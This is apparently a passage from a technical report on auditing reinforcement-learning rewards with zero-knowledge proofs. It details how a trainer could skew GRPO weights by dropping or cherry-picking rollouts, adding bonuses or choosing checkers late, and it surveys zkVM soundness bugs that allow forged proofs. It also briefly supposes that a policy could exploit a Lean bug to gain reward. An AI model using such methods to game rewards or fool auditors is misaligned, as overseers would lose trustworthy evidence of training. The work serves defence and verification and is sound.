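With all eight answers, the weights of those that name the company add up to zero, so naming it brings no advantage. After the trainer drops four, every answer that names the company has a weight of +1 and every other answer has −1, so the policy learns to name the company. The average reward is still 0.5, and the trainer has a valid proof for each of the four remaining rewards.

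Changing the rewards after scoring can be just as effective. GRPO is unaffected if the trainer adds the same number to every reward in a group or multiplies them all by the same positive number, but a bonus for just one answer does affect it. If four answers are all right, each gets a reward of 1 and the policy learns nothing from them. Adding even 0.01 to the first reward gives that answer a weight of 1.73 and the others −0.58, the same weights as if only the first were right.

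When a reward has several parts, the trainer can also change which answer scores higher by rescaling one of them. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a right answer has a style score of 0.2 while a wrong one has 0.9. The totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the right answer scores higher. If the trainer doubles the style scores, the totals become 1.4 and 1.8, and the wrong answer scores higher.

To prevent all this, the proof has to cover the whole group and every step from the raw score to the weight. For a group of $G$ rollouts, the statement becomes

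$$r_i = f(x, y_i, h), \qquad s_i = b(r_i, y_i), \qquad A_i = \frac{s_i - \mathrm{mean}(s_1, \dots, s_G)}{\mathrm{std}(s_1, \dots, s_G)},$$

for every $i$ from 1 to $G$. Here $b$ is a committed rule for bonuses, penalties and scaling, and $s_i$ is the reward that training uses. The extra arithmetic takes a few equations per rollout, which is negligible next to the proof of $f$. If the training method discards some rollouts, as Ring-lite's does, the proof must also apply a committed discarding rule to the full list.

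The trainer could still generate 32 rollouts and commit to a list of only the 16 it prefers, even if it must prove that each listed rollout came from the policy. Song's system for commercial language models has a similar limit. Its security bound covers a provider that abandons proofs and tries again, but explicitly excludes one that keeps redrawing its own random number until it likes the reply.

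For training, the trainer can solve this by fixing the random seed for each position in the list, using a number from the auditor, as for a generative judge. Each position then has only one possible rollout. But the trainer has to prove the policy's inference to show that it used the right seeds. At 8,000 tokens per answer, proving 8.2 million rollouts would take about 165,000 GPU-hours, nearly four times as many as the training, even if FlashProve could handle such long texts and random choices at its current speed.

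Proving only a random sample of groups takes much less compute. If the trainer has replaced rollouts in 1% of its groups, checking 299 random groups gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered group. Proving all 16 rollouts in each of the 299 groups would take about 97 GPU-hours.

The last step is to show that the update used the proved weights. A trainer could prove a complete and honest list, then train on different numbers. Only proving or rerunning the update can rule this out, and no one has yet proved the updates of a full-sized policy in a reinforcement-learning run. Until that is possible, a trainer that keeps its model parameters secret would have to rely on secure hardware for this step.

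### Commitments that come too late or cover the wrong thing

A trainer that chooses its checker after seeing the rollouts can often find one that gives the rewards it wants. Researchers have the same freedom when they choose their analysis after seeing the data. To guard against this, Zhang labelled each finding as either planned in advance or exploratory. In Xin's audit of math graders, two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewritten answers, so a trainer that could pick the setting afterwards could choose the reward for about half of such answers.

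A digest doesn't show when it was made, so the auditor needs evidence that the commitment came before the rollouts. The trainer can send the digest to the auditor, who replies with a new random number that the trainer must use in the seeds for the rollouts. The trainer could not have known this number earlier, so the rollouts must have come after the commitment.

This procedure stops the trainer from fitting the checker to individual rollouts, but not from fitting it to the policy's general tendencies. The trainer could first run the same policy on the same prompts in private, study its answers, write a checker that favours some of them, and still commit to it on time. An auditor would have to find the bias by testing the checker.

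Honest trainers sometimes need to repair a checker during a run. They can publish a new commitment that applies only to later rollouts, with a record of what changed and why. Earlier rewards stay tied to the old version, so trainers cannot replace only the rewards they dislike.

A commitment can also be on time but incomplete. Song's design is a useful model of what to include. The provider commits to the weights, number formats, tokeniser, text templates, hidden instructions, sampling rule, stopping rule and permitted rounding errors. Everything except the weights is small enough for the prover to open in full inside every proof. The published commitment fixes the weights, so the provider cannot decide later what a missing piece contained. For a checker, the commitment should similarly include the parser, the settings, the instruction limit and the rules for crashes and retries. The trainer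 can change any of these at any time if the commitment leaves it out.

Song's system does not guarantee that the output of outside tools is true. The same applies to a checker that uses a recorded reply from a web server. The commitment fixes the recording, but without the server's signature it does not show that the server sent that reply.

The digest of a 1.5 GB container image commits the trainer to every file in it but doesn't show the auditor what the files do. The trainer could commit to an image whose test program gives extra credit for a certain phrase and still produce a valid proof of every reward. The usual remedy in software security is a reproducible build, a public recipe from which anyone can rebuild the image and get the same digest. Inspectors can then concentrate on the recipe and the files the trainer wrote. If those files are secret, the trainer and the auditor can agree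 on an inspector who reads them and signs the digest. A compiled math grader is far easier to inspect than a container image, which is another reason to start with math.

### Bugs in the proof system

A soundness bug lets a trainer prove a reward that the checker never gave, and the forged proof looks like any other. This makes it more dangerous than a completeness bug, which stops the trainer from proving a reward that the checker did give.

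Wen and colleagues explain an earlier soundness bug in OpenVM that shows how small the cause can be. Some RISC-V instructions contain a 12-bit number, which the zkVM split into two pieces and put back together as

$$\text{number} = p_0 + 256\,p_1.$$

The number 4,095 splits into 255 and 15, and the second piece should always be below 16. OpenVM did not check this or compare the result with the number in the instruction, so a prover could replace 15 with 31 and OpenVM would accept a calculation with 8,191 instead of 4,095. The missing limit on the second piece serves the same purpose as the limit on the remainder when a network's numbers are rounded.

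Ordinary testing misses such bugs because an honest run always gives the right result. Wen and colleagues built a tool called BEAK that looks for them in two ways. It runs programs in the zkVM and in a reference simulator and compares the results, which reveals completeness bugs. It also changes individual values in the zkVM's record of a run and checks whether the equations still hold. The team counted a soundness bug only if the zkVM's own verifier accepted a full proof of the altered run. They tested BEAK on 37 known bugs and then searched the latest versions of six zkVMs for new ones:

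| zkVM | Known bugs found | New bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVM | 11 of 11 | 5 |
| Jolt | 7 of 7 | 0 |
| Nexus | 3 of 3 | 2 |
| SP1 | 2 of 9 | 0 |
| RISC Zero | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| Pico | 1 of 2 | 6 |

The developers have fixed all 14 new bugs, some of which allowed forged proofs. Of the 37 known bugs, BEAK found all nine that affected completeness but only 16 of the 28 that affected soundness. An earlier tool found five bugs in total. BEAK found no new bugs in SP1, but this is weak evidence that none exist, since it missed seven of the nine already known there. BEAK also does not test the cryptography that turns the equations into a proof.

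zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* describes another tool that looks for both kinds of bug. It also compares zkVMs with one another and with a reference simulator. It found seven new bugs in SP1, Pico and OpenVM. Three made valid programs impossible to prove. In the other four, the zkVM broke the RISC-V rules when executing a program, but a later stage rejected the run, so none led to a false proof. The tool also reproduced a known soundness bug in RISC Zero, since fixed, that let a prover forge the values a program read from memory.

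One of the completeness bugs involved a register that must always hold zero. RISC-V allows a program to add 7 and 3 and write the result to this register, which discards it. SP1 and Pico could not prove the execution of such a program, because one part of the proof contained the 10 and another required a zero. Since the policy writes the programs, it could trigger a bug like this by accident.

A zkVM can also be sound while a library that its programs use is not. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports a critical flaw of this kind in an OpenVM library (CVE-2026-46669). The library checks pairings, which are operations on elliptic curves that many digital signatures and short proofs depend on. It accepted a value from the prover without fully checking it, so a dishonest prover could make any false pairing equation appear true. zkSecurity's AI auditing tool found the flaw,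 and human experts confirmed it. OpenVM fixed it in version 1.6.0.

The flaw does not affect a math grader that never uses pairings, but it could affect a reward program that checks raters' signatures or a proof from the company behind a judge. The trainer compiles the library into the program, so updating the zkVM does not repair a program the trainer has already committed to. The auditor has to know which library versions a digest covers and reject any with known flaws.

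If someone discovers a soundness bug after training, the existing proofs become much weaker evidence, but the commitments remain. A trainer that kept its data can use a corrected zkVM to prove the same rewards again, or a random sample of them. The auditor can also ask the trainer to prove a sample of the rewards in two different zkVMs, so that a forger would need a bug in both. However, two zkVMs may share a bug. Wen and colleagues found that three zkVMs had independently broken the rule about the zero register.

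### What formal verification has covered

Formal verification can rule out whole classes of bugs, but existing projects cover only parts of a proof system. Succinct and Nethermind verified the core of SP1 Hypercube. According to zkSecurity, they proved soundness, meaning that any run satisfying the equations for an instruction carries out that instruction correctly. They did not verify completeness, and a completeness bug involving a valid jump instruction later turned up. Completeness is harder to verify because the proof has to cover both the equations and the program that fills in the prover's values.

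Solberg reports that FlashProve's Lean proofs cover the protocol's soundness, completeness and zero knowledge. Anthropic has tested the C++ and GPU programs that carry out the protocol, but has not proved them correct. An auditor worried about errors in the fast verifier can check a random sample of proofs with the slower Lean version.

Song's system comes with 28 Lean modules, which cover soundness, a method for choosing tokens at random and working versions of the verifier. The zero-knowledge property of its newest prover remains unproved. Checking the system's guarantee in Lean also doesn't strengthen it, and by default the system still tolerates errors in almost half of the computation.

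*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by Dalal, describes similar work on VEIL, Succinct's method for adding zero knowledge to some hash-based proof systems with about 3% more proving work. Anthropic's model Claude formalised VEIL's main theorems in Lean. This supports the claim that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but someone still has to judge whether those assumptions hold in a real system.

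Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make the general point in *The proof is in the spec* that a machine-checked proof covers only its own model and specification. For example, even a flawless Lean proof of the statement behind VRMaaS would not stop a trainer from scoring a different text, because that statement does not cover where the network's input came from.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) argues that AI-written Lean code can provide important evidence, but only after further tests. As with a policy's Lean proofs, a reader should at least confirm that the theorem matches its description and that the proof adds no unexpected axioms. Xena also notes that Lean itself has had a soundness bug. Such a bug could let a policy earn a reward for a false theorem, and it could also undermine the verification of the system that proves the reward. Rechecking both the policy's proof and the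 system's verification with an independently written kernel would make these failures much less likely.
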